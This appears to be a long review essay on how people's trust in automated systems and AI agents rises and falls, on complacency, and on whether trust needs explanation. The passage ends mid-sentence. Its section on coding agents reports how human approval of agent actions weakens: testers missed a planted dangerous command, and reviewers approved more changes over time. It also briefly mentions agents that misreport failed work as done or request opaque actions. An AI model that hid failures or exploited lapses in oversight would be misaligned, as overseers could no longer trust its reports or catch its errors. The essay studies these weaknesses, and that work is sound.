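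Suppose the officer starts with one notional success and one notional failure, so she expects the vehicle to succeed half the time. After 18 successes, her expectation is 19/20, or 95%. Then the vehicle loses a load. If she counts the failure once, her expectation drops to 19/21, about 90%, and 19 further successes bring it back to 95% (38/40). If she counts it five times, her expectation drops to 19/25, or 76%, and she needs 95 further successes to return to 95% (114/120). The weight of five is illustrative and doesn't come from an experiment.

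More generally, if a success counts as 1 and a failure as $w$, the number of successes needed to restore trust to its earlier level $t$ is

$$n = w\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Even when a user gives failures no more weight than successes, a more trusted system needs more successes to make up for a failure. It needs one at 50% trust and 99 at 99% trust.

The weights also determine where trust settles in the long run. If the system's reliability $r$ (here simply its chance of success) stays constant, Guo and Yang show that trust approaches

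$$\frac{r\,w^s}{r\,w^s + (1-r)\,w^f}$$

With equal weights this equals $r$, so trust becomes calibrated. If failures weigh more, trust stays too low, however long the user works with the system. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) fitted a related model to data from people working with a robot and found weights of 3.79 for success and 4.54 for failure, so a failure weighed about 1.2 times as much as a success. The table applies three ratios to the officer's case.

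| Weight of a failure relative to a success | Expectation after the lost load | Successes needed to return to 95% | Long-run trust in a vehicle that succeeds 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 19 | 95% |
| 1.2 (fitted) | 90% | 23 | 94% |
| 5 (illustrative) | 76% | 95 | 79% |

Guo and Yang tested their trust model on 39 people who flew four simulated drones and received imperfect alerts about threats. After ten training trials, the model's predictions typically differed from a participant's reported trust by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 and 0.14 for two older models. The fitted weights were generally larger for failures than for successes. The model didn't suit some participants whose trust swung widely throughout, or four who reported almost no trust whatever the drones did.

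The model also assumes that the system's ability never changes and that the user learns immediately whether each task succeeded, but either assumption may be wrong for software agents.

### How much more failures count

Researchers usually describe trust as slow to build and quick to lose. Yang and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant over three days. Their trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped steeply when it failed on trials 26 and 40. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a robot on construction-style tasks. Average trust rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after a successful delivery and fell to 57.0 after a failed one. The robot also made a glad expression when it succeeded, which may explain some of the rise.

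In the memory test, Yang and colleagues recorded many more failures per person. Each correct recommendation raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points out of 100 on average, and each wrong one lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0. In the two comparisons where only the correctness of the advice differed, wrong recommendations lowered trust 2.6 and 3.1 times as much as correct ones raised it.

Much of this difference may come from arithmetic rather than a bias against machines. An adviser that is right 80% of the time gives four correct answers for every wrong one. If each wrong answer lowered trust only as much as a correct answer raised it, trust would climb to the top of the scale. For trust to settle, a failure has to move it about four times as far as a success. In Guo and Yang's model with equal weights, a failure moves trust $t/(1-t)$ times as far as a success. Average trust at the end of the memory test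 was about 71 points, which gives a ratio of 2.4. The comparison is rough, since a rating of 71 is not the same as a 71% expectation of success, but it allows only a modest extra weight on failures, in line with the fitted ratio of 1.2 and far from five.

Other reactions in the memory test are harder to defend. When participants first chose correctly and then received wrong advice, their trust fell by 5.0 points if their final answer was wrong but by only 3.7 if it was right, although the adviser had made the same mistake in both cases. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias. An officer with the same bias would lose less trust in a vehicle that drove into a river if the blood it was carrying stayed dry. Correct advice also raised trust more when the participant had first been wrong (1.9 points) than when they had been right (1.2). That could be a bias too, but a correct answer to a question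 the user found hard may be better evidence of the adviser's ability.

The timing and kind of failure also affect trust. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites evidence that trust falls most after the first failure and less after later ones. It also suggests that users may adapt more easily to a repeated failure than to varied ones, which is another reason to prefer a system that always fails on one kind of delivery to one that fails at random. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), people watched a robot clear a table, and a failure appeared to reduce trust more when trust was higher, as the model predicts.

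Behaviour can lag behind these ratings. In the construction study, participants' trust dropped after one failure, but 90% were still willing to let the robot try again. After two failures, only 63% were willing.

Users may also lose trust when a system hasn't made an error. *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (2023) describes a driving-simulator experiment in which 122 people lost trust after malfunctions and also after the car asked them to take over, which can be the right thing for a car to do. In another study, unexpected behaviour also reduced trust, though less when the system explained its decisions.

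### Whether trust requires useful performance

Experiments that track trust in systems of different accuracy mostly support the intuitive idea that people will trust a system only if it performs well and consistently. In the memory test, average trust after 40 trials was 56.6 with a 70% reliable adviser, 73.8 with an 80% one and 81.6 with a 90% one.

In *Do I Trust a Machine?* (Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues, 2018), people inspected drinking glasses in a simulated factory with four advisers that were 100%, 90%, 80% and 70% accurate, using each for 30 trials. Participants saw the true state of the glass after every decision. By the end, their average trust in the advisers matched the order of the advisers' accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust in the perfect adviser reached 1 after 13 trials, while trust in the 70% adviser fell to 0.33. The study analysed only 21 people, and all of them used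 the perfect adviser first, which may have made the others look worse.

Users fell into two groups that the average did not show. Thirteen people distinguished sharply between the advisers, and their final trust in the three imperfect ones ranged from 0.08 to 0.73. For the other eight, the range was 0.70 to 0.94, and their ratings did not follow the order of the advisers' accuracy.

Participants' reliance on the advisers hardly varied with how much they trusted them. They followed every adviser, including the 70% one, more than 90% of the time. This was sensible because, without other information about the glass, they could only have guessed.

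The alternative also determines how reliable an aid must be to help. Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined the results of earlier experiments and found that diagnostic aids below roughly 70% reliability can be worse than no aid. A lookout who correctly identifies 80% of vehicles by eye will do worse if she defers to an aid that is right 65% of the time, and reading its messages takes her attention away from the road. For the glass inspectors, who couldn't see the glass, the same aid would have been an improvement, since it still beats a coin toss. The 70% figure is therefore an average over particular tasks and not a general minimum. An aid must also be much more reliable to be safe to leave alone with something irreplaceable than it must be to be useful.

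*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* notes that people may keep depending on an aid that is less than about 75% reliable, even when they would do better to ignore it. Trust can also grow without any improvement in performance. *Oops, I Did It Again* cites a study in which people's trust in a small humanoid robot rose over several sessions although its error rate stayed constant. It also cites logistics staff who came to trust an imperfect planning system as they learned to anticipate its suggestions and correct them.

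People can trust a system, and even more readily rely on it, before they have any evidence that its performance is stable and useful. Performance matters more for whether trust lasts, and only if users can see the results. However, trust is justified only if the system's performance is in fact stable and useful.

### When reliability rises or falls

Trust doesn't always follow changes in a system's reliability. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues had people identify the dominant colour in a display with help from an automated adviser whose reliability changed over 300 trials. For one group, reliability fell from 100% to 50%, and trust started high and declined, as expected. Trust also declined in another group, for whom reliability rose from 50% to 100%. In a second experiment, reliability rose from 70% to 100% and trust increased. Rittenberg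 and colleagues conclude that trust is difficult to recover once someone has used a system of low reliability.

Guo and Yang's model offers one possible reason, since it counts a failure on the first trial as much as a failure on the last. If reliability rose steadily from 50% to 100%, the adviser was right on about 75% of the trials. A user who counted every trial equally would estimate its reliability at about 75%, even though it had stopped making mistakes by the end. Weighting failures 1.2 times as heavily as successes lowers the estimate to 71%. For the group that started at 70%, the same calculation gives about 83%. Someone who began the experiment expecting a success rate between 71% and 83% would therefore finish with less trust in the first case and more in the second, which matches the results.

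But the model also predicts that trust in the 50% group would drop quickly and then partly recover, whereas Rittenberg and colleagues report only a decline. Participants may have stopped paying attention to the adviser before it improved, because if there were just two possible colours, an adviser that was right half the time was useless. Rittenberg and colleagues also found that reliability affected trust more as people became more confident in their own judgement.

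The advice from the experiment is to let users start only once a system is reliable enough. Developers of software agents often release an early version instead and improve it every few months. Participants in the experiment kept seeing the adviser's answers, but a user who stops delegating to an agent after a bad week gets no new evidence about it. That user may never learn that a later version is better, so undertrust can last indefinitely.

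### Why users' estimates go wrong

Most people see too few cases to judge a system, even one that never changes. Suppose 100 officers each send an identical vehicle on 20 trips, and each trip has a 95% chance of success. About 36 officers will see no failures, and about 26 will see two or more. Suppose also that each officer estimates the success rate by adding one imagined success and one imagined failure to the trips they saw. An officer who saw no failures will expect 95% of future trips to succeed. An officer who saw two failures and counts each one five times will expect 63%.

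A single number also doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. After forty clean trips, the model's expected success rate is 41/42, or almost 98%, and the officer may remember that figure without considering how much lower the true rate could be.

Users also miss some errors. A lost load of blood is hard to overlook, but a software agent that refunds the wrong customer may report that the job is done, and the user will count the refund as a success. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time and its user notices only one failure in four, the agent will appear to succeed 95% of the time.

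Jones and colleagues tested what happens when people cannot see errors. Participants first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, which students in an earlier trial had answered correctly only 47% of the time. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot. In four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The researchers measured its influence in the fifth.

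When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the consistently helpful chatbot 67% of the time and the consistently unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the unhelpful chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the helpful one. After four conversations with an adviser that was always wrong, they had not learned to distrust it. The questions were chosen to be hard enough to leave people unsure, and someone who knows the subject would probably catch more of the bad advice, but people often delegate work that they find hard to check.

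Success on easy tasks can mislead people about difficult ones. A user who keeps one running total for everything will count forty trips on a flat, dry road as evidence about a night crossing in the hills. The gap in performance between kinds of task can be very large, as it was for Claude Opus 4.6 between retail and car insurance work. Keeping a separate total for each kind of task would help, but each total would then include even fewer observations.

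Finally, users' estimates of a system's accuracy may drift even if the accuracy doesn't change. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, had people review the output of systems with constant accuracy. Those reviewing objects detected in images thought the system was getting worse, while those reviewing topics assigned to texts thought it was getting better. In the image task, people who corrected the outlines of objects rated the system as less accurate than people who only marked its answers right or wrong, possibly because fixing errors by hand makes them more memorable.

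### Complacency

A long run of success creates a different danger because users stop watching. When a rare failure comes, they are slow to notice it and don't know enough about the situation to respond. Researchers call this complacency. Liehner and colleagues give the example of a driver who died when his Tesla hit a barrier at about 70 miles per hour. Investigators found that he had been playing on his phone and had not tried to slow down.

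Checking a system less as it proves itself can be reasonable. Suppose that watching the vehicle's camera feed takes the officer five minutes and always prevents a loss, and that a lost load is as bad as 1,000 minutes of wasted work. Watching is then worthwhile only if the chance of failure is above 0.5%. If she starts as though she had already seen one success and one failure, her estimate falls below that threshold after 199 trips without a failure. However, by the rule of three, such a record is still consistent with a failure rate of about 1.5%, three times the threshold. The greater the possible loss, the longer she should keep watching, but her sense of how likely a failure is depends only on what she has seen.

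Checking less also makes failures harder to see. An officer who no longer opens the boxes on arrival won't find the ones that got warm, so the vehicle's record looks better to her and she has even less reason to check.

Rodriguez (2023), in *"Good Enough" Agents*, argues that a somewhat less reliable system can help people calibrate their trust, because they see several errors and keep using their own judgement. In one of his experiments, which had 119 participants and a simulated robot, lower reliability helped people recognise erroneous cues. This can be reconciled with Rittenberg and colleagues' advice to begin with a reliable system if the errors are few enough that the system remains useful, as with the group that began at 70%. But nobody should make a blood delivery vehicle less reliable to keep its operator alert. Training is a better place for the errors, and Rodriguez lists it, along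 with repeated exposure, among the most workable remedies for overtrust.

### Whether users of software agents check less over time

Researchers can look for these effects outside the laboratory in records from coding agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed the use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asked for permission before each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

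Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, though some users may have been adjusting the settings to their taste, and people who reach 750 sessions may have been more willing to delegate from the start. This approach is also limited in high-risk settings, because an interruption can't undo a payment or a deleted database. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions in a separate sample were irreversible, but approval beforehand matters most for those actions.

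Other records confirm that users of these agents take an active role. *SWE-chat* (2026) found that people pushed back after about 46% of their prompts to Claude Code, and about as often when the agent was writing all the code.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied a later checkpoint, where a person reviews an agent's proposed change before it enters a shared project. The study followed 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of the reviewers' experience to 42.4% in the last, while comments on the code fell by 22%. About half the reviewers came to approve changes more often, and 28% less often.

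The researchers think habit explains this better than a well-founded rise in trust, but they acknowledge that the agents' code may have improved. Their main comparison shows that reviewers became stricter with code written by people over the same period. This rules out a general softening, but it is also what one would expect if only the agents were getting better. Better code would also need fewer comments. Their strongest evidence is that a reviewer's experience predicted approval, while the calendar date did not. But experience and date increase together for any single reviewer, and half of the reviewers had done about 17 reviews or fewer, which leaves little data for separating the two effects.

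To tell complacency from justified trust, researchers need to know whether people catch errors. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) comes closest to measuring this. The company reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, which proves little by itself because most requests are harmless. It also reports a study of 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks and, partway through, saw one request replaced by a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

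The decline fits complacency, but most testers missed the command even at the start, before they had much of a track record to rely on. They were also in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the result to support replacing these requests with an automated check. Real users do look harder at some things, and they reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, perhaps because a plan is easier to judge than a line of code and comes up less often.

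Fatigue may explain as much of this as trust does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that human review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had approved actions automatically, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the action would do. In one of these, the agent asked permission to run a setup script without showing its contents, so even a user who distrusted the agent and read the whole request could not have known what they were approving.

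## The argument that trust requires knowing when and why a system decided

A user who approves a setup script without seeing its contents may know from long experience that the agent's requests have usually been safe, but she can't tell from that whether this script is safe. Many writers on explainable AI conclude from such cases that where mistakes do serious harm, a good record can't justify trust by itself, and the user must also know when and why a system acts. Some parts of this argument are much stronger than others.

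### Three things to know about a car that brakes

Tesla's self-driving software once classified the full moon as an orange traffic light, and cars slowed down in the middle of the highway. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) uses the case to show how hard such mistakes are to anticipate. The case also helps distinguish three kinds of knowledge that are often grouped together as "transparency."

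The first is how the system works in general. Suppose a driver knows that cameras film the road, that a neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples) labels the objects in each picture, and that a planning program brakes for red and amber lights. Even if she also knew the value of every number in the network, she would still be surprised when the car braked for the moon, because the rule that it brakes for amber lights is true but doesn't predict that. Engineers have the same difficulty. They can inspect every operation, but there are too many to survey, and a person can rarely interpret a single calculation.

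The second thing to know is when the system acts and under what conditions it succeeds or fails. A driver who has read that the car may slow down under a low full moon can expect the next mistake and take over, even if she doesn't know what in the network causes it.

The third is why the system took this action and not another. Without knowing this, the driver can't judge what has just happened. A car that brakes hard on an apparently empty road may have detected a child behind a parked van or reacted to the moon, and both feel the same to her. She may also want to know why it braked instead of changing lanes.

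A driver can know why the car acted on one occasion without knowing when it will act again. For example, a driver who learns that the moon triggered the brakes still doesn't know whether other bright, round objects will. The headline of the news report that Buijsman cites also mentions billboards and Burger King signs.

### The questions DARPA set for users

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began a programme on explainable AI in 2017. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes the intended users as people who depend on a system's recommendations or actions, such as an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle along a route. The programme started from six questions these users would want to ask. The table gives invented answers for the braking car.

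| Question | Possible answer | Kind of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you do that? | The network labelled the moon an amber light. | Why |
| Why not something else? | The planner brakes for amber whenever there is room to stop. | Why |
| When do you succeed? | In daylight, and on moonless nights. | When |
| When do you fail? | On clear nights with a full moon low over the road. | When |
| When can I trust you? | On trips that avoid those conditions. | When |
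| How do I correct an error? | Press the accelerator, then report the case. | What to do next |

None of the six questions is about how the system works. Early AI programs could print a trace of their reasoning steps, but Gunning and Aha write that summarising a system's inner workings this way did not give users a sufficient explanation.

An explanation cannot fully answer two of the questions. The programme's answer to the sixth is that the user will know why the system erred, but a driver may know that the moon caused the braking and still be unable to retrain the network. The answer to the fifth depends on the stakes as well as the conditions. A car that brakes needlessly one night in fifty may be acceptable on a quiet road but dangerous with a lorry close behind.

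In the programme's test for autonomous systems, the operator used explanations after the mission to review what the system had done and then decide which future tasks to delegate to it. Such explanations can improve later delegation decisions, but they come too late to affect the mission they explain.

### The argument in four steps

Writers who say that trust requires explanation rarely set out the whole argument in one place. Put together, it runs as follows:

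1. A track record is evidence about the conditions in which the system built it up.
2. In high-risk settings, the cases that matter most often fall outside those conditions.
3. Only the reasons for a decision, and the limits within which those reasons hold good, show whether the record applies to a new case.
4. Warranted trust, meaning trust for which a person has good grounds, therefore needs both a record and knowledge of when and why the system decides.

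A little arithmetic shows what the first two steps claim. If a share $q$ of future trips will involve conditions missing from the record, the overall failure rate is

$$f = (1-q)\,f_{\text{old}} + q\,f_{\text{new}}$$

Suppose a car fails on 0.1% of familiar trips and 5% of its future trips will be unfamiliar. Since nobody knows $f_{\text{new}}$, the failure rate on unfamiliar trips, the overall rate could be anything from about 0.1% to 5.1%. Another million familiar trips would improve only the estimate of the failure rate on familiar trips.

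Roff and Danks (2018) make the military version of this argument in *Trust but Verify*. They write that one kind of trust rests only on judgements that something is predictable or reliable, and that it suits all kinds of artefacts. Their talk *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System* calls this "thin" trust. It requires knowing what the trusted party will do, and it works in known contexts. "Thick" trust requires knowing why the party will do it, and it carries over to new contexts. A soldier needs only thin trust in a rifle but needs thick trust in other soldiers, because a battlefield changes quickly and training can't include every situation.

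An autonomous weapon fits neither case. It adapts to its surroundings, so its behaviour is harder to predict than a rifle's, and soldiers are unlikely to know why it does what it does. Roff and Danks conclude that, for weapons of the near future, more autonomy means less trust. They suggest three remedies, which an army could combine: a specialised handler like those who work with military animals, training the weapon together with the whole unit, and a new way of developing and buying such systems so that everyone understands their uses. A dog's handler learns its dispositions by living and working with it, even though the dog can't explain itself. So on this account, a person may come to know "why" in the relevant sense without receiving an explanation.

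Step 2 also applies especially strongly in war, because an enemy will look for conditions that the record doesn't cover. In Increment's interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks mentions that pieces of tape can make a car's software read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. An enemy who finds a trick like that will use it as often as possible. Danks adds that engineers are good at building systems that are reliable in particular contexts, but that those systems aren't necessarily good at recognising which context they are in. If so, a person will often have to warn that the record no longer applies.

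For step 3, the best evidence comes from systems that gave right answers for the wrong reasons. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compare them to Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but got about 90% of his answers right by reading the questioner's reactions. Similarly, the winning program in an image recognition contest recognised many horses by a copyright watermark on the photographs, and for years neither the organisers nor the entrants noticed. Explanation methods that highlight the parts of a picture behind a decision can reveal such a fault from a single image. Petkovic (2022), in *It is not "accuracy vs. explainability"*, describes medical programs that achieved high accuracy by detecting which X-ray machine had taken the picture, because sick and healthy patients had been X-rayed on different machines.

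These cases show that a good record can conceal a method that will fail elsewhere. A test on horses without watermarks would also have exposed the method, so an explanation wasn't the only way to find it, but nobody thought of running that test until they saw the explanation. Experts produced the explanations during development, using special tools, and a driver on the highway has neither the tools nor the time.

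Scientific American's *How Can We Trust AI If We Don't Know How It Works* takes the argument furthest. It argues that trust requires predictability, which AI lacks because nobody can search a self-driving car's trillions of parameters to find out why it swerved. But an opaque system can behave predictably, like agent A, which always failed on the same kind of delivery. Samek and Müller make a narrower and more convincing claim. They accept that a phone camera or a translation program needs little transparency as long as it performs well, and require more only where a single wrong decision can endanger life or lose a great deal of money.

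### Reliability without explanation

The main counterexample comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and patients were right to take it. Plausible but false explanations can also do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed otherwise.

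The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that explainability should not come before accuracy in fields where the underlying causes are poorly understood. As Buijsman reports the argument, preferring explainable systems over more accurate ones harms patients, because less accurate systems miss diseases and send people for unnecessary tests. That preference also sets a standard that doctors often fail to meet.

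*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) gives this position a theory, computational reliabilism. Its example is an imaginary program, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. Under this theory, medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right if a reliable process produced it, whether or not anyone can follow the calculation. Reliability depends not only on a high score but also on checks against known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether a result merely reflects how the model was built, the history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert judgement.

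They also argue that the demand for transparency leads to a regress. Suppose a program, P, explains the decisions of an opaque program, A. The user needs some reason to believe that P describes A correctly, and P may be just as hard to survey. Explaining P would take a third program, and so on. The regress has to stop at something the user accepts because it has proved reliable. This is a strong argument against substituting explanation for testing, particularly since explanations can be inaccurate, but a weaker one for doing without explanations. Once engineers have tested P against A's behaviour, they can use P to learn things that A's score does not show, such as which pictures have a watermark.

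Durán and Jongsma are often cited for a broader claim than they make. They distinguish being justified in believing a result from being justified in acting on it. If a program detects a raised risk of infection in a premature baby, one doctor may give antibiotics at once while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects, and reliable data can support either choice. Durán and Jongsma therefore want people to stay involved in the decision. But they were writing about an advisory system, and when an agent acts by itself, no doctor decides whether to act on the result. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, also point out an apparent inconsistency. Durán and Jongsma say computational reliabilism doesn't require transparency, yet elsewhere in the same paper they call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing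 reliability.

Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, extends the objection from medicines to people. Scientists who classify data can't guarantee that they considered only the relevant features, and all of them, because much of human thinking is hidden even from the thinker. Other people still have rational grounds to trust their classifications. Petkovic, who wants both accuracy and explainability, similarly grants that most passengers don't know how an autopilot works and fly because they know that a trusted agency has certified the aircraft.

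The comparison with people gives less reason to trust a system in new situations. A passenger can foresee many of a human driver's mistakes, such as missing a turn when tired, because she makes them herself. Her own experience doesn't help her foresee that an automated car might brake for the moon. In the autopilot example, the user doesn't need to have the knowledge that warrants trust. Passengers can leave that knowledge to the certifying agency, but the agency must have it.

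Even a strict defender of reliability needs some of the knowledge the argument demands. The obvious answer to steps 1 and 2 is to use a system only in conditions where someone has validated it, which requires no explanation of any particular decision. But someone still has to know what those conditions are and notice when they no longer hold, and this is the "when" in the argument. The disagreement is over whether people also need to know why the system made a given decision.

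### Why opacity might make outcomes worse

Véliz and colleagues note that aspirin's mechanism stays constant, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new information. Even a fixed algorithm can become wrong when the world changes. They imagine a program that correctly treats living near a toxic factory as a sign of severe cancer. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the program may still lead patients from that postcode to have surgery they don't need. The error would be hard to see, because after surgery a patient whose tumour was harmless looks just like one who was cured. Someone who knew that the postcode influenced the diagnosis would know to worry when the factory closed. Véliz and colleagues recommend randomised trials for detecting the error, so they don't claim that explanation alone would be enough.

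Buijsman's reply accepts, for the sake of argument, that only outcomes matter. An accurate system produces good outcomes only if the people around it use it well and can correct it, and he argues that opacity gets in the way of both. All the evidence he gives for the first point comes from advisory systems:

- Schemmer and colleagues asked people to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Those without help were right 55.5% of the time. Those who saw the output of a program that was 86% accurate were right 53.9% of the time, largely because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements.
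- Yin and colleagues told some participants that a model was 95% accurate and others that it was 60% accurate. The first group agreed with it 81% of the time and the second 75%, so a large difference in stated reliability barely affected what people did.
- Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job candidates. Recruiters with an 85% accurate assistant did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, and put in less effort.

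The results challenge the view that an accuracy figure is all a user needs. They don't yet show that explanations help, because people might rely on a system just as badly with one. Buijsman acknowledges that the common methods, such as scores showing which features mattered most, have produced little or no improvement in people's decisions and none in their ability to predict the system. He infers that these methods fail to explain. He may be right, but this makes it hard to test whether explanations help, since any that don't can be said not to count as explanations. His better evidence is a study by Spatola in which people solved puzzles with a chatbot. Those who received only answers relied on it more than those who also saw explanations, and they kept relying on it when its answers got worse. In two other studies he cites, explanations designed to make a particular task easier to check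 reduced overreliance.

Buijsman assumes that people will usually make the final decision in high-risk settings. But when a car brakes by itself, its accuracy largely determines the outcome, and the kind of inattention seen in recruiters matters less. The argument from poor oversight therefore gets weaker as autonomy grows, at least for single decisions. It still holds where a person supervises the system and can interrupt it, and where a person chooses what to delegate.

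The argument from correction transfers better, because every system that makes mistakes needs repair. People affected by a decision can't challenge the reasoning behind it unless they know what that reasoning was, and engineers who don't know why an error happened may fix the wrong thing. The moon is an easy example because anyone can see its resemblance to a traffic light, but Buijsman expects most faults to be subtler. He concedes that the hope for targeted repairs may be partly wishful thinking, because engineers can do little to a neural network besides retraining it on different data. Techniques that find and alter the internal parts responsible for a behaviour show some promise, though their side effects are hard to predict.

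Some critics have called the preference for explainable medical AI a "lethal prejudice". In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) respond that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, which could then go unused and help nobody.

Buijsman's conclusion is closer to his opponents' view than his title suggests. If an opaque system still leads to better results despite these difficulties, he sees no outcome-based objection to it. He also describes a health insurer whose software pays any claim that scores above a threshold, with regular checks on its accuracy. Employees examine the remaining claims without seeing the software's output. The software's reliability alone justifies the automatic payments, and an employee can give reasons for every refusal.

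### Whether a machine can be trusted or only relied on

Some philosophers would say that the whole debate misuses the word "trust". On their view, a person can depend on a machine as she depends on a clock, but trusting involves expecting something of the other party's motives. She may be disappointed when a clock stops, but it hasn't wronged her as a friend does by breaking a promise. Depending on something without expecting goodwill is usually called "mere reliance", which differs from reliance in the sense of something a user does. The Scientific American essay makes the related argument that people expect those they trust to act as they should, as well as predictably, and that AI doesn't respond to ethical norms or to what others think of it.

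Defence researchers tend to avoid the problem through their definitions of trust. *Trusted Partners*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes trust as a person's confidence in the reliability of a system's conclusions and in its ability to accomplish its tasks, which is close to mere reliance. *Trust in AI*, from the British defence institute RUSI, holds that people can trust AI without attributing intentions or morality to it. But it also argues that trust depends on more than performance, because commanders need suitable training, organisation and leadership too.

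The four steps depend little on who is right. An officer who accepts that her vehicle has no goodwill must still decide whether to send it into the hills, and she needs the same evidence whether she trusts the vehicle or merely relies on it. The dispute does affect what counts as an answer to "why". *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) argues that explaining an action by its reasons assumes a decision-maker with recognisable concerns and beliefs, which black-box models lack. Explanations of such models are better understood as causal, and users who mistake them for reasons may rely on the system too much.

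For step 3, a cause is enough. If the driver knows that a bright disc low in the sky set off the brakes, she can tell when it could happen again, without knowing what the car believed about the moon. A fluent explanation that gives reasons could mislead her into thinking the car weighed the danger as she would have.

*Justifiability and AI* (2026) argues that a model can be trusted without explanation as long as it is justifiable. It distinguishes motivating reasons, which actually lead to an action, from normative reasons, which count in its favour. Suppose an autonomous car brakes because of the moon, and a lorry happens to have stopped round the next bend. The lorry is a good reason to brake, even though it played no part in the braking. Justifiability works for assessing a past action. But to trust the car's next action, the user needs some assurance that its behaviour will keep matching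 good reasons, which a single coincidence doesn't provide.

### Where the argument holds

Whether to insist on explanation depends heavily on how often new conditions arise. Suppose an opaque vehicle loses 1% of loads in familiar conditions and an unknown share, $x$, in new ones. A second vehicle explains its decisions but loses 2% in familiar conditions. Its explanations let the officer recognise new conditions, and she then sends a human driver, who loses 5%. If a tenth of trips are new, the losses are

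$$\text{opaque: } 0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1x \qquad \text{explainable: } 0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 5\% = 2.3\%$$

The opaque vehicle is better only if it loses fewer than 14% of loads in new conditions, which nobody knows. If only one trip in a hundred is new, it is better even if it fails on every one of them. London's position is right in the second case and risky in the first. (The sum assumes that accuracy has to be given up for explainability. Gunning and Aha describe such a tension, but Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off.)

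The officer would do better than under either option if she had an opaque vehicle with known limits and sent the driver whenever a trip fell outside them. She would then lose only 1.4% of loads. In this example, all the benefit of explanation comes from learning when the vehicle will fail, so Step 3 is too strong. Learning a system's reasons is one way to find its limits, and a very good one for limits that nobody thought to test, as in the watermark and moon cases. Testing under deliberately varied conditions and a handler's long experience can also reveal them.

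With that correction, the argument holds well for rare, irreversible actions, such as driving the last of the blood into a river, deleting a company's only copy of its records or firing a weapon. There are few past cases to learn from, unfamiliar ones can't be tested safely, and the first failure may be the only one that matters. Someone therefore has to know the system's limits before it acts. If those limits are uncertain, knowing the reason for a proposed action also helps, provided there is still time to refuse. An accurate explanation afterwards can help people make repairs and decide what to delegate next, but it can't reverse the harm.

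The argument is much weaker for frequent actions whose results people can check and undo, like sorting photographs or paying small insurance claims. Step 1 is still true, but new conditions soon become part of the record, and the mistakes made in the meantime do little harm. Step 3 fails because checking the results shows whether the record still applies. This depends on somebody doing the checking, and users tend to check less as a system's good record grows.

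Braking belongs to both groups because a fleet of cars brakes millions of times, which gives its manufacturer a large record, but a collision from behind is irreversible for the people in it. The driver can't read and assess a reason in the second before the car stops, although a well-chosen message may help her respond. Before she sets off, the engineers and regulators who decided where the car may drive itself must already have most of the knowledge that would warrant her trust. She needs enough of that knowledge to tell on which nights she should be ready to press the accelerator.

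## Explaining unexpected actions: what to say and when to say it

A driver whose car brakes on an apparently empty road has a second or two to decide whether to press the accelerator, enough time to take in only a few words. Designers have to choose what she hears and when. Researchers have tested these choices with simulated cars, military robots and voice assistants. Most of their experiments measured whether an explanation kept trust high, which is easier to measure than whether the trust was justified.

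### "Car is braking" or "obstacle ahead"

In *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014), 64 university students drove a 12-kilometre course in a simulator. The students steered throughout, but the car braked by itself when a pedestrian or debris suddenly appeared. Depending on the group, they heard "Car is braking", "Obstacle ahead", "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" or nothing. The alert and the braking came about a second apart.

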